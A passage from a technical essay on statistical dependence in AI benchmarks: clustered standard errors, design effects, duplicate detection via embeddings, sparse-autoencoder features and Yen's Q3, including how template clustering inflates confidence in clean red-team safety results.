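The naive error assumes that items are independent. Adjusting it for clusters adds a sum over every pair of items in the same cluster, where each term is the product of the two items' differences from the average score. These products are mostly positive when a model tends to pass or fail a cluster's items together, which increases the error, and they roughly cancel when the items are unrelated.

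Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models' results on three benchmarks. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the two errors, and dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample sizes in the last column.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Naive error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
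| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but carries nearly three times as much information, because it has fewer questions per passage and their answers are less closely related. Solving the design effect formula for $\rho$, the correlation between answers in the same cluster, with average cluster sizes gives about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. MGSM's 250 problems carry more information than 250 independent questions would, because the models sometimes solved a problem in one language and failed it in another.

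These figures would change with other models. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated $\rho$, the correlation between tasks from the same repository, for 129 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. The median was about 0.034, and the middle 90% of systems ranged from 0.007 to 0.073.

Templates produce much stronger dependence. GSM-Symbolic turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills in different names and numbers. Qiu gave a small maths model 100 of these problems at a time and found a $\rho$ of about 0.74. The standard deviation of the model's score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. With the number of templates fixed, going from five variants per template to ten would reduce the standard deviation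 by only about 2%.

In a more extreme case, *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 6,690 questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules written by experts. They estimate an effective sample size of about 130, which widens the 95% interval for a model that scores 75% from about 1 point on each side to more than 7. When they resampled individual questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on a rating built from pairwise wins, but when they ran tests at the level of rules, they could not separate the top three models.

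An evaluator still has to decide what counts as a cluster, and a good fit of the formula does not show that the choice was right. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, into 35 groups by subject and difficulty, and found a $\rho$ of 0.40. When each test used all the problems from 12 groups, the scores varied roughly as much as the design effect predicted. When every test kept the same mix of subjects and difficulty, the ordinary interval contained the true score 99% of the time. The large $\rho$ therefore came from changes in the mix, not from problems sharing a source. Clusters should be things that another version of the benchmark would replace, such as passages or templates, rather than subjects that every version would include.

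### The error on a difference between two models

A comparison of two models needs its own clustered error. Let $d_{i,c}$ be model A's score on an item minus model B's. Miller applies the clustered formula to these differences:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{i,c} - \bar{d})\Big)^2}.$$

The error in comparing two models depends on whether the differences between their scores are related within a cluster. If some passages are hard for both models and others are easy for both, each model's scores are strongly clustered, but subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes the shared difficulty. The error on the difference can then be much smaller than the error on either model's own score.

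The clustered error on the difference between two models can also be larger. Suppose a benchmark has 100 passages with ten questions each. Model A gets every question right on 50 passages and every question wrong on the other 50, and model B does the reverse. Each model scores 50% with a clustered error of 5 points. The error on their difference is 10 points, compared with 3.2 points if the questions were independent.

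Clustering can reduce the standard error of the difference between two models' scores below its naive value. Suppose model A solves every MGSM problem in five of the ten languages, and model B solves every problem in the other five. Each model wins five times on each problem, so the differences add up to zero in every cluster. The clustered standard error is zero, while the naive one is 2 points. Zero is correct if the ten languages are fixed, because a new problem would split the same way.

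*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals in their answers, contains both kinds of calculation. Four models answered 120 prompts five times each. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258, so with 20 answers per prompt the design effect was 5.90, and the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent answers for comparing groups of prompts. To compare models, the researchers shuffled the results among the models within each prompt. They did not apply the design-effect correction here because every model had answered every prompt. The shuffle is a good test of whether the models behave identically on every prompt. But if two models differ on individual prompts and have the same average, repeated answers to one prompt are not independent evidence about that average, and the shuffle can make the comparison look too certain.

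A mixed model instead gives each cluster its own shift in difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that this model gives the same clustering correction as Miller's formula if all pairs of questions within a cluster are equally correlated. If the two corrections differ, some pairs of questions within a cluster are probably more closely related than others.

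Clustering also raises the number of questions a new benchmark needs. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions. If the questions came in groups of ten and the differences had a correlation of 0.2 within each group, the same test would take about 2,700.

### Claims that failures are rare

A red-team evaluation gives a model prompts intended to provoke harmful answers. If the model produces none, its developer may cite the result as evidence that such failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the prompts usually come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. In Kaur's worked examples with $\rho = 0.1$, ten prompts per template give a design effect of 1.9, and 25 give 3.4. In the second case, the effective sample size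 is 29% of the number of prompts.

Clustering makes a clean result more likely for a model with a given rate of failure, because the failures are concentrated in fewer templates and a test can more easily miss them all. To calculate the chance, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. If the average rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $m$ prompts from one template is

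$$\prod_{j=0}^{m-1}\left(1 - \frac{cp}{c+j}\right), \qquad c = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}.$$

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table applies the formula to a test of that size, using Kaur's illustrative values for $m$ and $\rho$, which were not measured on AdvBench. The third column gives the chance that a model that fails on 1% of prompts passes the whole test. The last column gives the highest failure rate consistent with passing every prompt, at 95% confidence.

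| Structure of the 520 prompts | Effective sample size | Chance of a clean result at a 1% failure rate | Upper limit after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 520 | 0.5% | 0.57% |
| 10 per template, $\rho = 0.1$ | 274 | 3% | 0.82% |
| 25 per template, $\rho = 0.1$ | 153 | 8% | 1.2% |

A developer who ignored the templates in the last row would claim a limit half as high as the evidence supports. The error could be larger, because a $\rho$ of 0.1 is low for prompts that share a template. With ten prompts per template and the $\rho$ of 0.74 that Qiu measured on GSM-Symbolic, the model would pass 38% of the time. Refusals may not behave like maths answers, but the result depends heavily on $\rho$, which developers rarely report. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading AI developers and found none that described the dependence between prompts.

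The effective sample size is a poor shortcut here, because treating the last row as 153 independent prompts would give a 21% chance of a clean result, compared with the beta-binomial figure of 8%. Kaur therefore warns against using an effective sample size in the standard exact interval for independent trials. A clean result also contains no information about $\rho$, since all the scores are the same and Miller's formula gives an error of zero. $\rho$ has to be estimated from other data, such as results for models that did fail.

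Several answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave 4 failures among 328 prompts, with five sampled answers per prompt. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a failure. The share of answers that fail is more relevant to users, but the report did not give the number of failures among the 1,640 answers.

### When there are too few clusters

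Clustered standard errors can be unreliable when there are few clusters. They rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent quantities has an approximately bell-shaped distribution. The number of clusters must therefore be large, regardless of how many items each contains. With only one cluster, the deviations from the average add up to zero, so the clustered standard error is zero even though the evaluator knows nothing about how another cluster would turn out.

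Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested ordinary and clustered CLT intervals on simulated benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew a model's overall accuracy $\theta$ at random and gave each cluster of questions its own accuracy around $\theta$. A second random number, $d$, controlled how far the clusters could differ, with a correlation within clusters of $1/(1+d)$. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained $\theta$. In small samples, both the ordinary and clustered CLT intervals contained it less often than they should.

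Their alternative is a Bayesian analysis with the same beta-binomial structure. It draws 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from a starting distribution and weights each pair by how well it predicts the number of right answers in each cluster. It then resamples the pairs in proportion to these weights and takes the middle 95% of the $\theta$ values as the interval. This was the only method tested that had the right coverage at every sample size.

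The test somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, which assumed the same structure that had generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues also ran it with true accuracies drawn from distributions other than the one the analysis assumed, and coverage stayed close to the target. Those checks changed the distribution of $\theta$ but not that of $d$, which determines how strongly questions are related. The results are a good reason to distrust clustered standard errors on small benchmarks, but a weak objection to using them on DROP, which has 588 passages.

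Qiu found the same weakness in real results. Confidence intervals computed by resampling whole clusters should have contained the true score 95% of the time, but they did so 85% of the time with ten GSM-Symbolic templates, 53% with two SWE-bench repositories, and never with one.

His remedy is to estimate $\rho$ from earlier evaluations and multiply the naive error by the square root of the design effect. For scores based on a single attempt per problem, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the clustered GSM-Symbolic tests, and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench. Results from just three earlier systems predicted the spread of SWE-bench scores nearly as well as results from ten. The correction worked less well when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%. It also works for a typical system but not necessarily for every one, because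 $\rho$ varies between systems.

### Diminishing information from added items

The same arithmetic limits how precisely a benchmark can measure ability in an IRT model. Under local independence, the Fisher information of the items simply adds up, so twice as many similar items give twice the information. Now suppose that each item has information $I$ and that the residuals, the parts of the scores that ability does not predict, have an average correlation of $\rho$ across all pairs of items. The whole benchmark then behaves like one large cluster, and $n$ items carry

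$$I_{\text{eff}}(n) = \frac{nI}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

As $n$ grows, this levels off at $I/\rho$, so the benchmark can never be worth more than $1/\rho$ independent items. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) turns the expression round to find how many observations it takes to match $n_0$ independent ones:

$$n = \frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1 - n_0\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.001$, the limit is the equivalent of 1,000 independent items. It takes about 1,000 items to reach the equivalent of 500 independent ones, and about 9,000 to reach 900. A correlation that looks negligible for any one pair can therefore greatly reduce the information in a large benchmark. The near-zero average correlations that *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reported for HellaSwag and other benchmarks do not rule out such a loss.

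The limit applies only if new questions are as strongly correlated with the existing questions as the existing ones are with each other. More questions on DROP's 588 passages could raise its effective sample size from about 1,030 to at most about 1,100. Questions on new passages would lower the average correlation between questions and so raise the limit.

Estimating such a small $\rho$ is difficult. A small 2026 exercise used results from about 70 models on roughly 1,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The first estimate was 0.039, which implied a limit of 26 items, but it relied on a mistaken correction for bias. Better corrections gave 0.0019 and then 0.0013, and fitting the curve to all the data gave 0.0008, which implied a limit of about 1,260. Random subsets of 200 problems gave 0.0015, plus or minus 0.0010.

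Part of the difficulty is that ability and the residuals are both estimated from the same answers, which lowers the average correlation between residuals by about $1/(n-1)$, or 0.001 for 1,000 items. The correction for this is as large as the correlation being estimated. The estimates support the general shape of the curve, but an evaluator could not use them to decide how many more problems to write.

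### Software that accounts for clusters

Several free tools can do these calculations if the evaluator supplies a cluster label for each item. *Scoring Metrics* documents the options in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. Its `stderr()` function takes a `cluster` argument and returns a clustered standard error. With the same argument, `ci()` computes a confidence interval using either a method that partly adjusts for having few clusters or one that resamples whole clusters. For right-or-wrong scores, `ci_wilson()` uses an effective sample size derived from the clustered error. That calculation fails when a red-team test finds no failures, because the clustered error is then zero.

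*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that reads results from two common evaluation tools, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. Its `cluster_ci` function resamples whole clusters, but its paired significance tests work item by item. Bowyer and colleagues provide their Bayesian methods in the `bayes_evals` library.

None of these tools can check whether a cluster label is the right one. UK AISI's example clusters the questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, by category. That would make sense if the evaluator has in mind a new test with different categories, but not if the new test would keep the categories and replace only the questions. The clustered standard error would also be unreliable with only a few broad categories.

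## Measuring the overlap between two questions

A cluster label is someone's judgement that certain questions belong together. An evaluator can check that judgement, or find unlabelled clusters, by comparing pairs of questions, using either their text or models' results on them. The text can be compared before any model is tested. Comparing results requires a response matrix with many models, but it can reveal links that aren't apparent from the wording.

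### Matching words

The simplest check is whether two questions are identical, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing. It rarely flags an unrelated pair, but it misses pairs that differ by even one word. N-gram matching can allow for small differences in wording. It splits each question into overlapping runs of $n$ words and flags a pair that shares a run, or a large enough proportion of its runs.

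*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* uses two school maths problems from GSM8K as its example of very similar text. In both, Zack's locker is half the size of Timothy's and Peter's is a quarter the size of Zack's. One problem gives the size of Peter's locker and asks for Timothy's, and the other gives Timothy's and asks for Peter's. The problems share an unbroken run of 18 words, so even a strict n-gram test would flag them.

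The other pair comes from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team. One is a GSM8K problem about spools of thread, and the other is a problem about socks from MATH, a harder set of maths questions. Both ask what percentage of a collection is a certain colour. The longest run of words they share is "what percent of her", so a practical n-gram test would miss them. Yet they are solved in almost the same way, except that the thread problem also requires adding light and dark shades of blue. The locker problems look far more alike, but one requires multiplying by eight and the other dividing by eight.

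Developers face the same difficulty when they try to keep test questions out of training data. The developers of Olmo 3 publish the model's training data and had tried to remove benchmark questions from it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched that data in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. For each test problem, they used a language model to judge whether any of the 100 most similar training texts had equivalent content. They found at least one such text for 77.5% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks. They also found one for every problem in MBPP, a set of simpler Python tasks, although none of the MBPP matches was an exact copy.

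### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings allow a comparison that does not depend on shared words. If two questions have embeddings $u$ and $v$, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the embeddings have length one, the denominator drops out, which leaves the text redundancy that *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* defines for a pair of items:

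$$R_{\text{text}}(i,j) = \langle \mathrm{Emb}(x_i), \mathrm{Emb}(x_j)\rangle.$$

The text redundancy of a benchmark is the average overlap across all pairs of its questions. This average is a poor indicator of copies, because a benchmark on one narrow subject can have a high average without containing any. The paper's chart comparing benchmarks also uses only ten random questions from each, or 45 pairs, which would miss most copies.

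No cosine value reliably marks a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues sampled from the 0.1% of training texts closest to each MBPP problem, and their language model classified about 40% of the sampled texts as equivalent to the problem. The proportion was higher among the closest matches, but a cut-off at the top 0.1% would still have been wrong more often than right. Kaisers and colleagues' limit of 27.4 degrees on MMLU, a cosine of about 0.89, matched some questions that have different answers, such as those on total and per-person carbon dioxide emissions. A stricter limit would exclude more of these pairs, but it would also miss more problems that have the same solution but a different story.

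Benchmarks built from templates can contain a lot of this hidden overlap. MuSR includes 250 murder mysteries, each written around a logic tree that a program generated. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on worked solutions to half of them, then tested it on both halves. They did the same with MBPP and with ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before training | After, on the half used in training | After, on the other half | Share of the gain that carried over |
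|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 97% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 57% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 14% |

Training a model on half of MuSR's mysteries helped it almost as much on the other half as on the half it trained on. The training did not help on True Detective, a separate set of mystery puzzles, where accuracy went from 28.3% to 27.7%. The model therefore probably learned something specific to how MuSR's mysteries are built. Some of the gain may have come from imitating the reasoning of the stronger model that wrote the solutions, rather than from similarities between the mysteries. The MBPP figure is uncertain because the two halves already differed by about six points before training.

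The study also trained the model on the texts in Olmo 3's data with the highest cosine similarity to MuSR, but this barely changed its accuracy. This is weak evidence against cosine similarity as a measure of overlap, because the highest similarity between any of those texts and a MuSR item was only about 0.40.

### Repeated requests in AdvBench

AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is a well-documented case of near-duplicates in a safety benchmark. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced it, explains that a language model wrote the requests. The researchers wrote 50 examples by hand, and each prompt showed the model five of them and asked for ten new requests. Such a prompt doesn't show the model what it wrote in earlier rounds, so repeats are likely.

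*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reported that 24 of the 520 requests (4.6%) were slight variations on asking how to build a bomb. That is the number of requests containing the word "bomb", so it is only a rough guide to how many repeat one another.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of harmful requests in AdvBench and counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other reached a threshold. More than 45% were duplicated at a threshold of 0.95 and more than 11% at 0.99. Each duplicated request matches at least one other, so AdvBench contains at most about 400 distinct requests at the 0.95 threshold. At 0.85, about 89% were duplicated, compared with about 6% of a GSM8K sample of the same size. At the same threshold, 16% of the requests in HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, were duplicated,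 compared with 3.5% of its GSM8K comparison sample.

Using samples of equal size was sensible, because each item in a larger set has more chances of a close match. However, AdvBench's requests are mostly one-sentence commands, while GSM8K's problems are short stories with their own names and numbers. Some of the difference at 0.85 may therefore come from the form of the requests, though the 0.99 figure is harder to explain this way.

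These clusters are a good reason not to treat AdvBench's prompts as independent when calculating how rare a model's failures are. However, the $\rho$ in that calculation cannot be determined from text similarity, because it depends on how often a model gives the same kind of response to similar requests.

### Features inside a model

*Qwen-Scope* compares questions by the activations they produce inside a language model. Activations are long lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large dictionary. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as the presence of Chinese text. The autoencoders that the Qwen team released use 50 or 100 features for each activation, from a dictionary of 32,000 to 128,000.

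To analyse a benchmark, the team runs each question $x_i$ through a Qwen model and records $F(x_i)$, the set of features active at the question's last token (the last word or piece of a word). $F(D)$ is the set of all features that at least one question in the benchmark activates. The team then draws $n$ questions at random and calculates $c_n$, the average proportion of $F(D)$ that those questions activate. The benchmark's feature redundancy is

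$$\hat{R}(D) = \frac{1}{|F(D)|}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n.$$

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions that each activate 50 features. If they all activate the same 50, any one question covers all of them, so every $c_n$ is 1 and the redundancy is 1,000/50 = 20. If no two questions share a feature, the benchmark has 50,000 features and $c_n$ rises in a straight line from 0.001 to 1. The redundancy is then about 0.01.

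The team checked this measure against the models' results. They used Kendall's τ to calculate how closely random subsets of each size reproduced a benchmark's full ranking, then averaged over all sizes. A high average means that small subsets are enough to rank the models. Across 17 benchmarks and 26 checkpoints (saved versions of models in training), the two measures ordered the benchmarks similarly (Spearman's ρ of about 0.85).

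Part of that agreement could come from benchmark size. A larger benchmark on the same material will tend to score as more redundant on both measures, because a smaller fraction of its questions is enough to cover its features and to rank the models. *Qwen-Scope* points to two exceptions. GSM8K is more redundant than MMLU-Redux, even though MMLU-Redux has more than twice as many questions, and SuperGPQA has relatively low redundancy despite its 26,529 questions. These exceptions suggest that size doesn't explain all of the agreement, but a comparison that held size constant would be better evidence.

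The comparison is also between whole benchmarks, so it does not show that two questions with many features in common are duplicates. Two questions can activate similar features but differ greatly in difficulty. The result also depends on the model and the layer. Because the method uses only the last token, it misses anything the model represents only earlier in the question.

### Correlating the results

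An evaluator with a response matrix can correlate the rows of two items. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* calls this ranking redundancy:

$$R_{\text{ranking}}(i,j) = \rho(r_i, r_j),$$

where $r_i$ lists the models' results on item $i$ and $\rho$ is a correlation coefficient. The value for a whole benchmark is an average of the absolute correlations.

In the small table from the first section, the anatomy and contract-law questions (Q4 and Q5) have identical rows, so their ranking redundancy is 1. The original train problem and the version with smaller numbers (Q1 and Q3) have a correlation of only 0.58, because model D passes only the easier version. By this measure, two questions from different subjects are more redundant than two versions of one problem.

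The paper filters benchmarks by going through the items in order and discarding any item whose text or ranking redundancy with an earlier item is above a threshold. With a ranking threshold of 0.9, this filter would remove one copy of the train problem from the small table and the only question about contract law.

The paper's example of high ranking redundancy in GSM8K pairs a problem about two friends' coins with one about a score on a history test. The paper attributes the match to both problems requiring several steps with proportional quantities, but that is true of much of GSM8K. A simpler explanation is that the two problems are about equally hard and both separate strong models from weak ones.

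This filter is the first stage of EssenceBench, the paper's method for shortening benchmarks. The second stage is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate subsets and keeps those that best predict the models' full scores. With a subset of 400 of HellaSwag's roughly 10,000 items, every test model's rank differed from its true rank by at most 5% of the number of models. According to the abstract, 95% of models also stayed within that limit with 200 times fewer items, which would be 50 items. But in the paper's detailed results, only 73.8% of models did so with 50 items, and the share reaches 94.6% only when the limit is raised to 10%.

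In a separate test on GSM8K, the filter improved predictions mainly for small subsets, and its advantage shrank as the subsets grew. The subsets were always chosen to predict the score on the full benchmark, including any effect that repeated questions had on it.

### What raw correlation mixes together

The covariance between two items has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(P_i(\theta),P_j(\theta)\big)}_{\text{shared ability}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{local dependence}}.$$

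As the first section explained, ability alone can make unrelated questions correlate, so only the second part is a sign of excess overlap.

Suppose a benchmark contains a train problem, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated anatomy question. Each of 25 strong models has an 80% chance of passing any one of these questions, and each of 25 weak models has a 20% chance. If results on the train and anatomy questions are independent within each group, their raw correlation across all 50 models is 0.36, due entirely to the difference in ability. If the train problem and its paraphrase have a raw correlation of 0.84, then 0.36 of that comes from ability and the remaining 0.48 from duplication.

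Treating any two questions with a raw correlation above 0.8 as duplicates would work for these models. It would fail if the strong models had a 95% chance of answering each question correctly and the weak ones 5%, because even the unrelated questions would then have a correlation of 0.81.

Raw correlation can also be low for duplicate questions of unequal difficulty. If 90% of models pass one version of a problem and 50% pass a harder version, the correlation between the two versions cannot exceed 0.33, even if every model that passes the harder version also passes the easier one.

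### Yen's Q3, step by step

Yen's Q3 removes the part of the correlation that ability explains. An analyst first fits an IRT model to the whole response matrix to estimate each item's parameters and each model's ability. In the example, suppose all three questions have difficulty $b = 0$ and discrimination $a = 1$, the strong models have ability 1.39, and the weak models have ability −1.39. The formula from the first section then gives the 80% chance of success for strong models and the 20% chance for weak ones.

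The next step is to calculate the residuals, which are the actual scores minus the predicted chances. A strong model has a residual of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for a right answer and −0.8 for a wrong one. A weak model has 0.8 for a right answer and −0.2 for a wrong one.

Finally, the analyst correlates the two questions' residuals across the models. The table's last two columns give the number of models with each combination of results.

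| Models | Results on the two questions | Product of residuals | Train and anatomy | Train and paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Both right | 0.04 | 16 | 19 |
| Strong | One right, one wrong | −0.16 | 8 | 2 |
| Strong | Both wrong | 0.64 | 1 | 4 |
| Weak | Both right | 0.64 | 1 | 4 |
| Weak | One right, one wrong | −0.16 | 8 | 2 |
| Weak | Both wrong | 0.04 | 16 | 19 |
| Sum of products over all models | | | 0 | 6 |

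Each question's residuals average zero, and their squares add up to 8. Q3, the correlation between two questions' residuals, is therefore 0/8 = 0 for the train and anatomy questions and 6/8 = 0.75 for the train problem and its paraphrase. Both pairs had a positive raw correlation, but only the second pair has a positive Q3.

Analysts commonly flag pairs whose Q3 is above 0.20 or below −0.20. *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (Wallace, Chambers and Prather, 2018) applied this rule to 3,205 students' answers on an astronomy test. Two questions about the same set of four spectra had a Q3 of 0.51. One asked which object was at rest, and the other asked which of the moving objects was slowest. A student who can answer one is more likely to answer the other, even though the questions are different.

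Wallace and colleagues merged this pair and two others into combined questions with partial credit, because deleting one question from each pair would have lost information. They did not think the flagged questions were bad, but they did remove one question whose residuals were correlated with those of several others.

### Q3 on AI benchmarks

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* calculated Q3 for five benchmarks, using between 3,467 and 4,680 models for each. It fitted a three-parameter IRT model, which suits multiple-choice questions because it allows for lucky guesses:

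$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $c$ is the chance that a very weak model gets the item right. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's figures. It gives the average number of other items that would have a Q3 above 0.20 with a given item, if the reported share applied to every possible pair.

| Benchmark | Items | Mean Q3 | Pairs above 0.20 | Pairs above 0.30 | Flagged partners per item |
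|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 0.004 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 56 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 3 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 0.011 | 2.1% | 0.6% | 13 |
| ARC | 839 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 9 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 0.007 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 8 |

The paper concludes that local independence holds reasonably well and suggests that shared templates or topics explain the exceptions. But a low average can hide many small clusters of copies. If a benchmark contained 500 questions twice each, only 0.1% of all pairs would be copies, and the paper found a larger share of pairs above 0.20 on all five benchmarks. To find duplicates, an evaluator has to read the questions in the flagged pairs.

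The paper had already removed items that more than 95% of models passed and items only weakly related to the total score. The removed items could include questions that test a separate skill, in which case any dependence between those questions would have been removed too.

### Modification indices

Modification indices test for the same leftover links within a factor model, which explains the correlations between items by a small number of underlying abilities, or factors. The model normally assumes that the residuals of any two items are uncorrelated. A modification index estimates how much the model's fit would improve if that assumption were dropped for one pair.

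Let $\psi$ be the residual covariance between two items, which the model fixes at zero. Let $U$ be the slope of the log-likelihood (a measure of fit) at $\psi = 0$, and let $I$ be the information that the data contain about $\psi$. The modification index and the expected parameter change are

$$\mathrm{MI} = \frac{U^2}{I}, \qquad \mathrm{EPC} = \frac{U}{I}.$$

A modification index above 3.84 is statistically significant at the 5% level. The expected parameter change estimates the size and direction of the missing link. It is positive if the items are more closely related than the factors predict and negative if they are less closely related.

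Since $\mathrm{MI} = I \times \mathrm{EPC}^2$ and the information $I$ grows with the number of models, a trivial link can become statistically significant when there are many models. A residual correlation of 0.05 gives an index of at most about 7.5 with 3,000 models and about 0.5 with 200. An evaluator looking for duplicates should therefore convert the expected change to the scale of a correlation and sort pairs by it.

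*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied these statistics to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The researchers repeatedly drew small samples of items from the leaderboard's six benchmarks and fitted six factor structures, ranging from a single general ability to a general ability plus correlated abilities for each benchmark. Residuals remained linked under every structure, including those that fitted best.

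Grouping items by benchmark explained only some of the dependence between them. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled which items belonged to which benchmark, the more flexible structures still fitted well. The structures most clearly overestimated the link between MuSR and IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. The researchers suggest that some training methods may improve performance on one benchmark and harm it on the other.

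Hardy and colleagues explain that a large modification index does not prove that two questions are duplicates. Some models may fail to put their answers in the required format. If the factor model has no factor for this, any two questions that require the format will have correlated residuals, even if one is about chemistry and the other about law. Adding a format factor would remove that correlation, but a correlation between two copies of the same question would probably remain.

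The study's sampling is also better suited to finding general patterns than duplicates. MMLU-Pro alone has 11,864 items, so two particular items would rarely appear in the same small sample.

### How often text and results agree

*Qwen-Scope* also compared benchmarks by measuring the proportion of one benchmark's features that another activates. MATH activates 63% of GSM8K's features, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's, so MATH activates about six times as many features in total.

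For 28 pairs of benchmarks from a set of eight, the team compared this overlap with the correlation between the models' scores. Benchmarks that shared more features tended to have more strongly correlated scores, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.68. GSM8K weakened this relationship because its scores correlated strongly even with those of benchmarks that shared few of its features. The team attributes this to longer training, which improves a model's scores on most benchmarks. When the team used MMLU scores to adjust for general ability, the correlation between the two measures rose to 0.755. This adjustment is roughly equivalent to Q3, applied to whole benchmarks instead of pairs of items.

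A correlation of 0.755 means feature overlap accounts for a little over half of the variation in how closely scores are related. The 28 pairs reuse the same eight benchmarks, so they amount to far fewer than 28 independent observations. *Qwen-Scope* concludes that a suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K, but the evidence does not fully support this. MATH does not activate 37% of GSM8K's features, and its harder problems may not separate weak models as well as GSM8K's do.

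The evidence for individual questions is less encouraging, since Ailem and colleagues found a significant link between similar wording and similar results on only one of their four benchmarks. An evaluator could use text similarity to find possible duplicates and Q3 to check them. Two questions with similar wording and a high Q3 are probably duplicates. If Q3 is near zero, the small difference in wording probably matters, as it might between questions on total and per-person emissions. This check fails if nearly every model passes both questions, because their residuals then contain almost no information.

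### Too few independent models

The reliability of any overlap measure based on model results depends on the number of models. For unrelated items, Q3 varies by chance with a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of independent models. With 100 models, about 2.3% of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.20, or more than 11,000 falsely flagged pairs in a benchmark of 1,000 items. With 12 models, about a quarter of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.20. Estimating the abilities and item parameters adds further error, especially when there are few models.

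Using thousands of independent models would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but many models are not independent. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified or merged versions of a few base models. These versions tend to make the same mistakes, so they add less information than the same number of independent models would.

This affects how to read the Q3 results in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, which also come from the Open LLM Leaderboard. If the leaderboard's thousands of models carried only as much information as about 135 independent ones, chance alone would put about 1% of unrelated pairs above 0.20, close to the shares the paper reports for HellaSwag and ARC. But chance would put only about 0.02% above 0.30, and the paper reports 0.2% for both benchmarks. So some of the dependence is probably real, even if many of the pairs just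 above 0.20 are due to chance.

The Q3 averages also allow an estimate of how much precision a benchmark loses to many tiny correlations, as described in the previous section. Taken at face value, ARC's mean of 0.011 gives a design effect of $1 + 838 \times 0.011 \approx 10$, so its 839 items would measure ability roughly as precisely as 80 independent ones. The same calculation gives about 240 for HellaSwag's 5,600 items. These figures are rough because the published averages are rounded and a poorly fitting IRT curve can shift many residuals in the same direction. A search for duplicates would not reveal this loss of precision, because it comes from hundreds of thousands of weak correlations rather than a few strong ones.

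## How many separate abilities a suite measures

Whole benchmarks can overlap, just as single questions can. BBH and MMLU-Pro overlap on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of open models by their average score on six benchmarks. Pairwise correlations reveal such overlap, but they do not show how much there is across the whole suite. *BenchScope* summarises the suite in one number, its effective dimensionality (ED).

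### Effective dimensionality

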